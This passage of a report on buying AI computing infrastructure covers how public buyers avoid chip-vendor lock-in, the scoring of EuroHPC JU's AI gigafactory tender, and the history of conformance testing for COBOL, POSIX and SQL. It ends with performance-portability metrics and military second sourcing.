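| "Must run CUDA", for software not yet written | Barred without an approved brand-name justification | Barred in almost every case |
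| "Must contain Nvidia GPUs" | Barred without an approved brand-name justification | Barred except in rare cases |
| "No Nvidia products" | Barred without a separate legal ground, such as security | Barred without a separate legal ground |

A laboratory that depends on CUDA can usually get a suitable machine without requiring CUDA by name. It can give bidders the source code of its main programs, state the results and speed it needs, and let them decide how to meet those requirements. Nvidia would offer CUDA, while AMD could convert the programs to HIP and show that they worked. The laboratory would then compare bids instead of assuming that only one company could meet the need.

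If no rival can run the programs acceptably, both legal systems allow purchases from a single supplier in limited circumstances. But American law does not let an agency avoid competition because it failed to plan ahead. The EU's Court of Justice set a similar limit in January 2025, in a case about the Czech tax administration, which had hired IBM to maintain its information system without an open tender because IBM held exclusive rights to the software. The Court ruled that an authority cannot rely on such rights if it is itself responsible for the situation, and that judges should consider its conduct both when it signed the original contract and afterwards. A European authority that keeps commissioning programs for one make of chip, without acquiring the source code or considering alternatives, may therefore find each later single-supplier purchase harder to defend.

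## Writing the requirement and scoring the bids

A buyer with a lawful requirement still has to decide how strict to make it. Bidders can meet a weak requirement just by stating good intentions, while a strict one may drive away the suppliers the buyer most wanted. The tender for the EU's AI gigafactories is a useful example because EuroHPC JU published its wording and scoring formula, which together show how much a bidder gains by avoiding lock-in.

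### From an expectation to a penalty

| Form of the demand | Effect on a bid that falls short | Cost in lost bids | What the buyer secures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stated expectation | None | None | A signal about future tenders |
| Points in the evaluation | Loses points but can still win | Few or none | Portability, if the points outweigh its cost to the bidder |
| Plan with a date | Loses points, or fails if it has no plan | Few, because plans are cheap to write | A promise, backed by whatever payments are still due on that date |
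| Pass/fail condition | Buyer rejects it | Every bidder who can't comply | A product that works on delivery |
| Contract duty with penalties | Winner must comply later or pay | Some, and higher prices from the rest | Lasting compliance, or compensation |

The right choice depends on how many suppliers can already comply. Suppose the research centre in the earlier examples expects five bids for its $30 million order, and only two bidders can run its programs on a second make of chip. A stated expectation would probably attract all five bids and change none of them. A pass/fail condition would leave only two bids. If the better of those two costs 10% more than the best of the five, the condition costs the centre $3 million, which is less than the $4 million it gained from portable programs. But if one of the two bidders withdraws, the other has no competitor and can charge far more.

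Points let the centre limit what it will pay. Many buyers give the lowest price full marks and score the others in proportion, so a bid that costs twice as much gets half the marks. Under that method, the right number of points for portability is

*points = price weight × value of portability ÷ (lowest price + value of portability)*

If price carries 40 points and the lowest bid is $30 million, portability worth $4 million merits 4.7 points. Awarding it 10 points could lead the centre to pay up to $10 million extra. That is too much for a single purchase, but reasonable if the centre expects portability to save $4 million on each of its next two purchases as well.

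A plan with a date suits a product that isn't ready yet, such as a PyTorch back end for a new chip. But bidders then compete on how convincing their plans sound. The buyer can correct this by copying the winner's plan into the contract and holding back a payment until the product works.

Penalties make such a promise more credible, but bidders charge for the risk. A supplier that estimates a one-in-four chance of paying $4 million will add about $1 million to its price. American courts generally enforce a fixed sum only if it was a reasonable estimate of the buyer's loss, so the centre should keep a record of how it calculated the sum.

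### What the gigafactory tender asks for

EuroHPC JU's *Tender Specifications* (2026) say that bidders should present plans for a "European-based and controlled" software stack, covering cloud and AI, that will be running no later than year four of operation. EuroHPC JU expects the stack to include open-source solutions "as much as possible", meaning open-source frameworks, open standards and European platforms, "where these meet performance and market requirements". It adds that such approaches help "to mitigate vendor lock-in".

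ADRA had asked in its open letter for mandatory support for standards such as ONNX, OpenXLA and SYCL, but this passage doesn't require or name any standard. It also sets no test for "performance and market requirements", so a consortium can largely decide for itself whether an open product is good enough.

EuroHPC JU states the requirement more strongly in some places than in others. Under the minimum requirements, proposals "must include credible plans" for gradually adding EU-based software, but only "should" put the stack into operation. In the award criteria, EuroHPC JU calls the same stack an "elective development". A cautious bidder would conclude that it must submit a plan, but that the plan's content affects only the bid's score.

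Six weeks before the tender opened, EuroHPC JU's *Info session AI Gigafactories* (2026), a set of non-binding slides for bidders, listed the same expectation without a deadline or the proviso about performance and the market. The final text added both, and the proviso can excuse bidders from meeting the deadline.

The demand on hardware is weaker still. EuroHPC JU encourages bidders to consider European-designed chips for the expansion phase if they judge the chips mature and competitive enough, but it doesn't ask for a second make of chip. A consortium could therefore use only Nvidia GPUs, run Kubernetes and PyTorch under a European company's management software, and fully meet the expectation, even if every custom kernel depended on CUDA.

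The deadline also comes late in the contract. If a consortium signs in mid-2027, it has up to 18 months to open, so operation would start by the end of 2028 and the software could arrive as late as the end of 2032. Public payments run for five years from the opening, so the buyers would by then have one year of payments left to withhold, or at least €80 million for a large project. The contract for the expansion, worth up to four times as much as the first, can begin as soon as the EU has the money, possibly years before the software is due. EuroHPC JU would have more leverage if it made a working open stack a condition of that second contract.

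**Timetable.** Bidding for the large projects closed on 3 December 2026, and consortia for the medium ones have until 4 February 2027. EuroHPC JU separated the two deadlines on 5 November and, for technical reasons, discarded all draft and submitted tenders in its system, so bidders had to enter them again. It did not change the call documents, so the same wording and scoring apply to both project sizes.

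EuroHPC JU planned to select the winners in early 2027, according to *The EuroHPC Joint Undertaking launches the AI Gigafactories Call* (2026), but that plan assumed a single deadline in November. EuroHPC JU will not disclose any award until it has notified the bidders. It also cannot choose a project without a firm funding commitment from the host country, so a high-scoring bid can lose to a lower-scoring one whose government has finalized its budget.

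### What avoiding lock-in is worth in points

EuroHPC JU scores each bid in two parts. Part 1 is a quality score out of 100, of which technical merit makes up 40%, potential impact 20% and financial feasibility 40%. Part 2 combines that score (X1) with a score for the size of the facility and its services (X2) and one for price (X3):

*final score = 0.5 × X1 + 0.25 × X2 + 0.25 × X3*

Lock-in comes under supply-chain security, which has 8 of the 100 technical points. Technical points make up 40% of Part 1, and Part 1 makes up half of the final score, so supply-chain security is worth 1.6 points in the final score. The speed benchmarks have 15 technical points, which are worth 3 points in the final score.

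Bidders must also reach a minimum mark on most items or EuroHPC JU rejects their bids. Only marks above the minimum can affect the ranking of the remaining bids. The last column shows how many final points are available above the minimum.

| Item | Marks available | Minimum | Final points | Final points above the minimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supply-chain security, including lock-in | 8 | 4 | 1.6 | 0.8 |
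| Computing and network equipment, including software | 8 | 5 | 1.6 | 0.6 |
| Speed benchmarks | 15 | 10 | 3 | 1 |
| EU added value, including the open-source stack | 60 | 35 | 6 | 2.5 |
| Number of accelerators | 50 | 10 | 12.5 | 10 |
| Quality of services | 50 | None | 12.5 | 12.5 |
| Price | 100 | None | 25 | 25 |

A bidder gains 0.8 points by going from the minimum to full marks on supply-chain security. A bidder priced slightly above the lowest bid could gain as much by cutting its price by about 3%. A medium project could gain the same by adding 4,000 H100 equivalents, or about eight of Nvidia's Vera Rubin racks, to its first phase. A bidder can therefore earn as many points by buying more from the same supplier as by submitting the best possible plan to avoid depending on it.

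Lock-in is also only one of eight matters that EuroHPC JU lists for the supply-chain strategy, along with export controls, logistics, price swings and others. Bidders can improve their mark with letters of intent from major technology providers. A firm promise of chips from Nvidia would reassure the evaluators about delivery, but it could also deepen the consortium's dependence on Nvidia. The list includes "non-exclusivity of supply" and "bundling", so evaluators have grounds to mark down an exclusive deal, but nothing specifies how many marks to deduct.

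The open-source stack is one of five items under EU added value, which together are worth 12 points in Part 1 and 6 in the final score. EuroHPC JU doesn't give the items separate weights. If evaluators weighted them equally, the stack would be worth 1.2 final points, and a bid that got no marks for it could still get 48 of the criterion's 60 marks, well above the minimum of 35.

A consortium that expects a close contest has reason to pursue every point, because small differences can decide the result. But points work only if bidders compete. EuroHPC JU plans to choose three large projects. If it receives only three good bids, all three can win regardless of their marks for lock-in, provided they meet the minimums and have national funding. A buyer that expects few bids should rely less on points and more on a modest pass/fail condition or a contractual obligation.

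### Comparing prices for different chips

Price per chip-hour is a poor way to compare bids when one chip does seven times as much work as another. EuroHPC JU therefore gives each accelerator an index score, with Nvidia's H100 set at 1, and divides the price by that score. A bidder must quote a separate price for each type of chip it offers.

| Accelerator | Index score | Number needed for 40,000 H100 equivalents | Hourly price equal to €1 for an H100 |
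|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H100 | 1.00 | 40,000 | €1.00 |
| AMD MI355X | 2.32 | about 17,240 | €2.32 |
| Google TPU v7 | 3.34 | about 11,980 | €3.34 |
| AMD MI455X | 6.80 | about 5,880 | €6.80 |
| Nvidia Vera Rubin NVL72, per GPU | 7.26 | about 5,510 | €7.26 |

Suppose two consortia bid for a large project (the prices here are invented). One offers Nvidia's Vera Rubin GPUs at €7.26 an hour for managed development platforms and €10.89 for ready-to-use AI services. Dividing by 7.26 normalises these prices to €1.00 and €1.50. Platforms count for 60% of a large project's price and services for 40%, so the combined price is €1.20. The other consortium offers AMD's MI455X at €6.12 and €9.52. Dividing by 6.80 normalises these to €0.90 and €1.40, for a combined price of €1.10. The AMD bid gets all 100 marks for price, and the Nvidia bid gets 100 × 1.10 ÷ 1.20, or 91.7. This gives the AMD bid a 2.1-point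 advantage in the final score, more than the whole supply-chain item is worth.

The H100 is only a unit of measurement. If EuroHPC JU had used AMD's MI355X instead, every normalised price would have been 2.32 times as high, but the marks would have been the same because they depend on the ratio between bids. A consortium doesn't have to buy any H100s, and EuroHPC JU wants newer chips. Bidders may offer chips not on its list, including European ones, if they calculate the index from the maker's official data and independent experts confirm it.

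**How the index works.** The calculation starts with the chip's speed at each numerical precision, meaning the number of bits it uses to store a number. For each precision, it combines the speed of the arithmetic with the speed at which memory can supply data:

*combined speed = 1 ÷ (1 ÷ memory limit + 1 ÷ arithmetic speed)*

For eight-bit numbers, the H100 can perform about 1,979 trillion operations a second. EuroHPC JU uses fixed factors to convert the chip's memory bandwidth into a second limit, 1,675 trillion. The combined speed is about 907 trillion, lower than either figure, because a chip with fast arithmetic and slow memory spends time waiting for data.

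The index then averages the results, with 5% of the weight on 32-bit numbers, 35% on 16-bit, 37.5% on eight-bit and 22.5% on four-bit. The H100 has no four-bit arithmetic and scores zero on that part, which helps newer chips look much faster. Double precision has no weight. That makes sense for an AI facility, but a weather service that copied this index could buy a machine poorly suited to its work.

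The index also leaves out software, so it can favour a challenger with strong hardware and immature software. If a rival's chip reached only 70% of its stated speed on users' programs, those users would pay 43% more for the same work than the normalised price suggests. The speed benchmarks partly correct for this because they draw on MLPerf, the industry's standard set of AI speed tests. But chip makers tune for the well-known models in those tests, so a laboratory with unusual programs should also run its own tests.

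A consortium may offer several types of chip, and EuroHPC JU averages their normalised prices, weighted by how much computing each provides. Suppose two bidders tie for the lowest price at €1.20, each offering one make of chip. If the first moved a fifth of its capacity to another make with a normalised price of €1.50, its average price would rise to €1.26. It would lose 1.2 final points because the other bidder would still charge €1.20, and it would gain only 0.8 even if the second make raised its supply-chain mark from the minimum to the maximum. At that share of capacity, the second make is worth adding only if it costs less than about 17% more than the first. A buyer who wants mixed facilities could award separate points for them, or compare prices only within each make.

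EuroHPC JU uses several makes of accelerator to set later prices. For the expansion, 80% of the normalised price will follow inflation and the cost of renting three accelerators, one each from Nvidia, AMD and Google. If those rents fell by 40% while inflation added 5%, the public buyers would pay about 30% less per unit of computing. The formula stops a consortium from charging 2027 prices for years, even if it has only one chip supplier, but it doesn't help users move their programs to another supplier's chips.

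### European control and openness

The gigafactory tender often mentions European control and open source together, but a software stack can have either without the other. A European company could own all the code of a closed cloud platform that runs only on Nvidia's chips. PyTorch and Kubernetes are open source, but US-based foundations govern them.

European control reduces the risk that a foreign government or parent company will cut off a service or demand its data, while openness makes it easier to replace the firm that maintains the software. Neither guarantees a second supplier of chips.

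EuroHPC JU isn't consistent about whether it wants European control, openness or both. In most places it asks for software that is European-controlled and, as far as possible, open. In the scoring guidance for computing equipment, it rewards progress towards a stack that is European-controlled "and/or open source", so either would do. Under EU added value, all five items concern European technology or control, and only one includes openness. A consortium would therefore score better with a closed European product than with an open international one, even if more chip makers support the open one.

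The tender's sovereignty conditions also need not cover all of each facility. Large customers such as American cloud companies may run their share of the capacity themselves, and their services can be exempt, although users must still be screened. Open Future argued that the customers big enough to make a gigafactory profitable will probably include the companies whose dominance the EU wants to reduce. The same customers could weaken an interface rule. If the rule covered only the computing time that public bodies buy, a consortium could comply in one hall and leave the rest of the facility unchanged.

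### The Commission's sovereign cloud tender

The European Commission took a firmer approach in October 2025, when it opened a tender worth up to €180 million over six years to buy cloud services for EU institutions. It also published a Cloud Sovereignty Framework for judging the bids, which rates each bidder from level 0 to level 4 on eight objectives. Level 0 means that companies outside the EU have exclusive control, and level 4 means complete EU control with no critical foreign dependencies.

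These levels serve as a pass/fail condition, because the Commission rejects a bid that falls below the minimum on any objective. Bids that pass also receive a weighted sovereignty score, which counts towards the award:

| Objective | Weight |
|---|---|
| Supply chain | 20% |
| Strategic control, such as ownership | 15% |
| Operations | 15% |
| Technology, including open interfaces and open-source licences | 15% |
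| Law and jurisdiction | 10% |
| Data and AI | 10% |
| Security and compliance | 10% |
| Environmental sustainability | 5% |

Openness falls mainly under the technology objective, which carries 15% of the sovereignty score. That score is only part of the evaluation, so the 15% isn't directly comparable with the 1.2 final points an open-source stack might earn in the gigafactory tender. The more important difference is that a gigafactory bidder can make up for a closed stack with good marks for data protection or European research, because one minimum covers them all. For cloud bidders, technology has its own minimum, which a good legal structure can't help them meet. They may still be able to offset a closed interface with other strengths within that objective, such as good documentation.

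The Commission could be strict because several European companies already sold cloud services. In April 2026 it chose four groups, led by Post Telecom, STACKIT, Scaleway and Proximus. The Proximus group includes S3NS, the Thales company that runs a cloud on Google's technology, so even this stricter test allowed American software under European control.

With four contractors, the Commission can choose a supplier for each new order. However, its framework measures control and dependence, not whether a program written for one contractor's service will run on another's. Few European accelerators exist, so setting a high minimum level of EU control for them could leave no bidders. A minimum level of portability would be easier to meet, since bidders could offer American chips as long as the programs can run on more than one make.

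### A model requirement

The research centre could combine three of the five forms. A pass/fail condition would cover what suppliers can already do, points would reward better performance, and a contract duty would require the supplier to maintain the result after delivery. The text below specifies a result without naming an interface, so a bidder may offer CUDA with a conversion tool, HIP, SYCL or something else. The five points come from the calculation for the centre's $30 million order, and the $4 million limit is the centre's estimate of what it would lose if its programs stopped being portable.

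> **Condition.** The supplier must deliver accelerators that run the programs in Annex A, compiled from source code, with the accuracy and minimum speed stated there. It must also show that the same source code compiles and gives correct results on an accelerator from a second, unrelated supplier. The supplier may use any interface or conversion tool, and the second accelerator need not be part of the delivery. **Award criterion.** A bid earns points for performance portability. The buyer measures how much work the programs do on each accelerator per dollar of purchase price. It divides the result for the second accelerator by the result for the one offered and multiplies by 5, up to a maximum of 5 points. **Contract duty.** The supplier must give the buyer the source code of any program it converts, with the right to change it and pass it to other suppliers. For five years, the programs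 must continue to meet the condition after each software update from the supplier. If they fail and the supplier does not repair the fault within 60 days, it must pay the buyer's reasonable costs of repairing it, up to $4 million.

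## Testing whether products meet the standard

Any bidder can claim in a tender that its product supports SYCL. If the buyer doesn't check, a supplier that spent two years on a good SYCL compiler looks the same on paper as one that spent two months on a bad one. The first supplier probably has to charge more, so a requirement without a test can favour the supplier that did less work. A conformance test lets the better supplier prove its claim and gives the buyer evidence to use if a losing bidder protests.

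In an October 1991 bulletin, NIST told federal agencies that they needed an independent, objective way to check suppliers' claims. It had written such a test for POSIX, the vendor-neutral Unix-like interface. Under its procedure, a laboratory ran a test suite on a product before the product could receive a certificate.

### From test suite to certificate

A test suite is a collection of small programs, each of which checks a product against one statement in the standard. One program might try to open a file that doesn't exist and check that the operating system returns the right error. NIST's POSIX suite covered about 2,000 such statements, according to Microsoft's *Background on POSIX Certification*. NIST (1995) estimated that a laboratory could install the suite in under three hours and run it in under two on a computer of the time.

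The supplier hired an accredited laboratory, which had to use the official suite unmodified. If the product failed, the supplier had to fix it and the laboratory had to run the whole suite again, because fixing one function can break another. The laboratory sent its results to NIST, which aimed to issue a certificate within three weeks. A laboratory that depends on suppliers' fees has some reason to be lenient, so NIST's review of the results was an important safeguard.

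A product could be certified without passing every test. Laboratories could record "unsupported" for an optional feature that the product lacked, or "untested" for certain statements that had no test yet, and NIST accepted both. A laboratory could also argue that a failure was the test suite's fault, and if NIST agreed, the failure no longer counted. Route Fifty's *NT is Posix-compliant, GSBCA decides; ruling raises questions* (1995) quoted Roger Martin, a NIST manager, who would not call such a result a true pass and preferred the wording "This test did not fail."

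Each certificate covered one release of a product on one model of computer. Tenders required certificates for both the operating system and the specific hardware, so a company that sold Windows on its own machines had to get those machines tested too. Certifying AI software is harder because chip makers release new compilers and libraries several times a year. A certificate from January may be weak evidence about the software a buyer is using in June. The buyer can require the supplier to run the test suite on every release and publish the results, and the buyer can then repeat some of the tests on its own machine.

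Finally, the buyer should test its own programs, because a standard suite checks only what is in the standard. At the research centre, ten programs with CUDA kernels use 60% of the machine's time, so testing those ten with real data would be more useful than testing the other 90. The centre should decide in advance how large a rounding difference it will accept, because two chips that add the same numbers in a different order can give slightly different answers without either being wrong.

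### COBOL: a purchasing condition long before a test

In a 1959 survey, the average cost of programming a computer installation was $800,000, and translating the programs for new hardware cost $600,000. The US Defense Department, which had 225 computers and another 175 on order, agreed to sponsor a committee of manufacturers and government users. By January 1960 the committee had approved the specification for COBOL, a programming language for business that any manufacturer could implement.

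According to an account on achint.pages.dev, the department announced "from the outset" that it would not buy or lease computers unless they ran COBOL. The historian Nathan Ensmenger describes a slightly looser condition in *The Computer Boys Take Over* (2010). A manufacturer could offer a machine without a COBOL compiler if it showed that COBOL would not improve the machine's performance, but none ever tried.

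On 6 and 7 December 1960, RCA and Remington Rand Univac demonstrated their COBOL compilers by running essentially the same program on both companies' computers, with only minor changes, according to History of Information's *The First Demonstration of Compatibility Between Computers Produced by Different Manufacturers Occurs*. Howard Bromberg, who was in charge of RCA's compiler, later described the event in a joint talk with Harold Lawson, who had worked on Univac's. According to Lawson and Bromberg's *The World's First COBOL Compilers* (1997), the visiting officials knew nothing about compilers but understood the value of running each machine's programs on the other. Bromberg remembered RCA's machine taking an hour or more to compile the program.

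The demonstration proved that independent implementations were possible, but it was a weak test of conformance because a program tests only the parts of the language it uses.

The purchasing condition can't be the reason RCA and Remington Rand started building their compilers, because they were already building them while the committee was still changing the specification. According to Bromberg, IBM dominated the market, and its competitors saw a common language as a way to compete with it on equal terms. By September 1960 every manufacturer on the committee had announced a compiler. The Defense Department may still have influenced these decisions, since a manufacturer could guess that the sponsor of a language would later want to buy it.

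The condition probably mattered most to IBM, which had its own business language, COMTRAN, and at first planned to combine COBOL with it. In late 1962 IBM announced that it would concentrate on COBOL instead. The risk of losing military orders is a plausible reason, although IBM's private customers also stood to save on conversion. Manufacturers then usually included compilers in the computer's price, so buyers did not have to pay extra for COBOL as they later did for OSI. The mandate most likely sped up the spread of a language that several companies already wanted to supply.

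Requiring suppliers to provide COBOL compilers did not ensure that the compilers were good. In 1962 the US Navy found that COBOL compilers processed between 3 and 11 statements a minute. At that rate, a program of 1,000 statements would have taken about 1.5 to 5.5 hours to compile. The first specification was also ambiguous, so two suppliers could follow it carefully and still build compilers that treated the same program differently.

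COBOL became a formal American standard only in 1968. Grace Hopper, who had led the Univac compiler work, returned to active duty in the Navy in 1967 and ran a group that wrote test programs for compilers. During the 1970s, more than a decade after the original condition, the government made validation a routine part of buying compilers. The Federal COBOL Compiler Testing Service's *COBOL Compiler Validation* covers version 5.1 of Control Data's compiler on a CYBER 74. The Service tested the same release on the same model again under a different operating system, because a compiler that works under one may fail under another. It could publish its reports in full, which let buyers see where a product fell short.

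### POSIX and Windows NT

NIST approved FIPS 151, the federal version of POSIX, in September 1988 and opened its testing programme in May 1991. NIST's 1993 revision, *Portable Operating System Interface (POSIX)*, was mainly meant to let agencies move programs between computers by recompiling the source code. It was compulsory only for new operating systems "where POSIX-like interfaces are required", so it didn't require every agency to buy POSIX systems.

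The standard covered basic services such as files, processes and terminals. NIST added some minimum requirements, including that each program be able to have at least 20 files open at once. The standard did not cover graphics or networking, and the engineers' association that wrote POSIX was still drafting separate standards for them.

Products from IBM, Sun and Silicon Graphics passed the conformance tests, according to the *FIPS 151-2 Conformance Validated Products List* published by Perennial, a private testing laboratory. So did a POSIX product for OpenVMS, an operating system that wasn't a version of Unix. The OpenVMS product did not support general terminal devices or modem control, which were both optional.

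To sell Windows NT to agencies that asked for POSIX, Microsoft added a POSIX subsystem, a separate layer that ran POSIX programs alongside Windows ones. Version 3.51 obtained certification. But Microsoft's *POSIX Compatibility* says that programs in this subsystem had no direct access to Windows networking or graphics. The subsystem also could not print directly. To get a fully conforming environment, an administrator had to use a disk partition formatted with NT's own file system and switch off a permission that Windows gave every user by default.

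A programmer who wanted to display a window with buttons therefore had to write for Win32, the main Windows interface, which Microsoft controlled. The program would not run on a Sun workstation without substantial rewriting. On the Sun, by contrast, a programmer could combine POSIX commands with graphics and networking in a single program. The graphics and networking interfaces weren't part of the tested standard either, but several Unix suppliers offered similar ones.

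The difference led to a dispute when Unisys won a Coast Guard workstation contract by offering Windows NT. Two competitors, C3 and Tisoft, protested that NT did not meet all the mandatory POSIX requirements and had not passed the main tests cleanly. The board that had ruled on the Air Force's Unix purchase rejected the protest and treated the POSIX subsystem as part of the operating system. Martha Gray, who ran NIST's POSIX testing programme, told Route Fifty that buyers who specify POSIX "need to be very specific". She worried that many did not realise which optional features NT lacked.

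Microsoft had met the rule as NIST wrote it. The Coast Guard could have asked for more, for example by requiring that its main applications compile and run on operating systems from two suppliers. But if it wanted to run Windows applications, the POSIX requirement helped it little and mainly gave the losing bidders grounds for a protest. A chip maker could do something similar today by supplying a SYCL compiler that passes every test while offering its fast AI libraries only through its own interface.

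### What federal SQL testing achieved

SQL is a language that programs use to search and update databases. NIST's *Database Language SQL*, also known as FIPS 127-2, made conformance mandatory whenever an agency bought a relational database, the kind that stores information in linked tables. It defined four levels of SQL but required only the lowest. Almost all suppliers sought certification only at that level, according to Gorman (2001), in *Is SQL a Real Standard Anymore?*

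Gorman, the secretary of the American committee that wrote the standard, strongly supported testing. He cited a study commissioned by NIST which found that a programme costing about $600,000 had saved about $35 million. Even a tenth of that saving would be more than five times the programme's cost.

A shared suite also spares agencies from writing their own. In Route Fifty's *NIST draws fire to plans to halt testing* (1996), Gorman estimated that each SQL test would cost about $4,000 to develop, or $1.2 million for a suite of 300. If 20 agencies each wrote a suite, they would spend $24 million, and the suites might contradict one another. He also said that certificates had reduced the number of protests.

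NIST decided to concentrate on tests for newer technologies. *Notice of Termination of Validation Services for Federal Information Processing Standards (FIPS)* (1997) announced that SQL validation would end on 1 July 1997. POSIX validation stopped at the end of that year, and *Notice of Delayed Termination of Validation Services for Federal Information Processing Standards* (1997) set 30 September 1998 as the last possible date for COBOL, Fortran and C validation. The test suites remained free to use, but agencies had to arrange their own testing.

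Executives of IBM, Informix, Oracle and Sybase, which together had more than 85% of the market, asked NIST to reconsider its plans for SQL. Wills, Saranga and colleagues (1997), in *The Role of NIST in SQL Standardization*, warned that agencies would start copying requirements from one supplier's literature, leading to more lock-in and more protests. The suppliers defended NIST's test even though it made their products easier to replace. They argued that it let them compete on performance instead of persuading large customers to accept their own versions of SQL. They also probably gave up little by supporting it, since their most distinctive features were outside the level that NIST tested.

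By 2001 fewer suppliers belonged to the standards committee, and Gorman's survey found that most planned to add the newest SQL features in non-standard ways. He had also predicted higher prices but couldn't find the records to check. It is hard to know how much of this the end of testing caused, because suppliers had non-standard features before 1997 and companies can leave a committee for many reasons. Basic SQL queries still move between databases fairly easily, but the more advanced features, which the federal tests never covered, vary much more.

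Testing continued after NIST stopped validating POSIX. Perennial lists an OpenVMS product whose conformance document dates from 2002, more than four years later. Suppliers could also fill in The Open Group's *Conformance Statement* to have a POSIX product included in a public register. But they had less reason to pay for certificates once federal agencies stopped routinely demanding them.

### The tests available in 2026

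Khronos publishes the source code of its test suites for SYCL and OpenCL, so a buyer can run them without the supplier's help. A supplier that wants to call its product conformant must join a paid programme and submit its results, which other participants can examine and challenge. Kubernetes suppliers run the official tests themselves and publish the logs. They must certify a new version at least once a year to keep their status.

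| Test | What it checks | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| SYCL | Whether the compiler accepts the language's features and produces correct results | Speed, mathematical and AI libraries, and features a chip may lawfully lack, such as double precision |
| OpenCL | Commands, the kernel language and the accuracy of mathematical functions | Speed, libraries, and most features added after version 1.2, which version 3.0 made optional |
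| Certified Kubernetes | Whether the standard commands for starting, connecting and managing programs work | Speed, and whether a program can use another make of chip |
| Kubernetes AI conformance, launched in November 2025 | Whether a platform offers functions that AI work needs, such as assigning accelerators to programs | Speed and portability of the programs themselves; it initially relied on suppliers' own answers and evidence |

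The missing libraries matter because AI programs spend most of their time in a few routines, which Nvidia has tuned for years. A newcomer could pass every SYCL test without offering any of these routines, and the research centre would then have to write its own or accept very slow programs.

Kubernetes certification has a different gap. The centre could package a compiled CUDA program and start it on a certified cluster with only AMD chips. Kubernetes would work correctly, but the program would fail because it could not find an Nvidia driver.

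A buyer can fill some of these gaps with existing tools. The centre could run PyTorch's own tests of individual operations on each bidder's back end to see which operations are missing or give wrong answers. It would need to measure speed separately, on the programs it uses.

### Measuring speed across several chips

A program that runs on two makes of chip but is ten times slower on one of them gives the buyer little real choice. *A Metric for Performance Portability* (2016), by John Pennycook and colleagues, combines a program's efficiency on several platforms into one number:

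*performance portability = number of platforms ÷ sum of (1 ÷ efficiency on each platform)*

This is the harmonic mean of the efficiencies. If the program fails on any of the platforms, the score is zero.

Suppose one of the centre's programs has an efficiency of 0.9 on an Nvidia chip and 0.6 on an AMD chip. The score is 2 ÷ (1/0.9 + 1/0.6), or 0.72. If the centre adds a third chip on which the program's efficiency is 0.3, the score falls to 3 ÷ (1/0.9 + 1/0.6 + 1/0.3), or 0.49.

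The ordinary average of the three efficiencies is 0.60, which understates the problem. Suppose the best possible version of the program would take one hour on each chip, or three hours in total. The centre's version takes 1.11 hours on the first chip, 1.67 on the second and 3.33 on the third, or 6.11 hours in total. The score is three divided by 6.11, or 0.49, so it weights the slowest chip by its share of the total running time.

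The score depends heavily on how the buyer defines efficiency. Application efficiency compares a program with the fastest version known on the same platform. *A Study of Performance Portability in Plasma Physics Simulations* (2024) used this definition, with the best time observed for each simulation on each machine as the baseline. But if every known version is slow, the fastest of them still gets a perfect score.

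Architectural efficiency compares a program's performance with the hardware's theoretical limit. *K-Athena* (2019), which presents a program for simulating magnetised gases, used this measure because comparable programs did not exist for all the machines. The program scored 62.8% against the speed of main memory. A score of 63% would be disappointing if it meant that a competing program ran much faster, but it could be excellent if no program had come closer to the hardware's limit. A tender that sets a threshold must therefore also specify the baseline.

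The centre might require a combined score of at least 0.7 across two named chips, using application efficiency. But a program with an efficiency of 1 on the bidder's own chip could pass with only 0.54 on the other. The centre can prevent this by also setting a minimum for each chip. A minimum of 0.8 would suit the earlier example, in which the rival's chip cost a fifth less.

The centre should apply the minimum score to each important program separately, because an average over ten programs could hide one that is unusable. It also needs to set a minimum speed in ordinary units, such as simulated days per hour, because a program can get a perfect score on two slow chips. The score is designed to exclude differences in absolute speed between chips.

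Bidders can raise their scores without making the software more useful:

| What the bidder does | Effect in the example | How the buyer can respond |
|---|---|---|
| Leaves out the chip with an efficiency of 0.3 | Score rises from 0.49 to 0.72 | Name the chips in the tender |
| Compares the program with a slow AMD version that takes 8 minutes, although the best takes 6 | AMD efficiency rises from 0.6 to 0.8, and the two-chip score from 0.72 to 0.85 | Publish the baseline times and let other bidders submit faster versions |
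| Tunes the software for the published test data | Score rises for those data only | Keep some of the data secret until the test |
| Writes a separate program for each chip | Score can reach 1 | Require a common source and limit the amount of chip-specific code |

Separate programs are the hardest trick to deal with, because some chip-specific code is reasonable. A program might share 95% of its source across chips and have a special kernel for each chip where speed matters most. Two entirely separate programs can run just as fast, but the centre would have to make every later change twice. The centre could ask bidders to report how much of the code is common to all the chips and check the figure by inspecting the source.

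The five-point criterion in the model requirement has a similar weakness. It compares the second accelerator with the one on offer, so a bidder could improve its ratio by tuning its own chip badly. The minimum speed in the pass/fail condition limits how far a bidder can do this but doesn't prevent it. If the centre replaced the ratio with the performance portability score and set the baselines itself, a bidder would lose points for poor tuning on either chip. The centre could rent both chips from a cloud company for the test, so that a small bidder wouldn't have to buy a competitor's hardware.

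## Keeping a second supplier: the practice of military buyers

A passing test shows that a second product works today, but doesn't ensure that anyone will still be making it when the buyer needs more. Armed forces have long had this problem with missiles and engines, which stay in production for decades and have few other customers. They often deal with it by second sourcing, which means helping a second company make an interchangeable product and giving it part of each order.

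### From one producer to two

The US Air Force picked Raytheon as the second producer of AMRAAM, an air-to-air missile that Hughes Aircraft designed in the early 1980s. In such an arrangement, the designer hands over its drawings, specifications and manufacturing instructions, and its engineers help with whatever the documents leave out. The second company builds a small trial batch, which the buyer tests as strictly as the designer's. Once the second company qualifies, the two compete for each year's order, and the lower bidder gets the larger share.

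The size of the shares affects the bids. Suppose the research centre in the earlier examples splits an order for 1,000 chips between two suppliers, and each chip costs $20,000 to make. If the winner gets 60%, a supplier that wins at $26,000 a chip earns $3.6 million. A supplier that loses at $30,000 still sells 400 chips and earns $4 million, so it would rather lose. With an 80/20 split, winning at the same price earns $4.8 million and losing earns only $2 million. But the loser's 20% must be enough to keep its production line open. A buyer can base the shares on the gap between the bids, and reserve the right to give the whole order to one company if the other's price is unreasonable.

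A second source can also disappear. Raytheon bought Hughes's missile business in 1997, and the Air Force was back to one producer of AMRAAM.

### What split orders saved

The buyer pays for the transfer, the second set of tools and the qualification tests. It also loses some of the savings that come with experience. If a producer's unit cost falls by 10% each time its total output doubles, two producers that each make half the missiles will have unit costs about 11% higher than a single producer would. Competition has to cut prices by more than that before the buyer saves anything.

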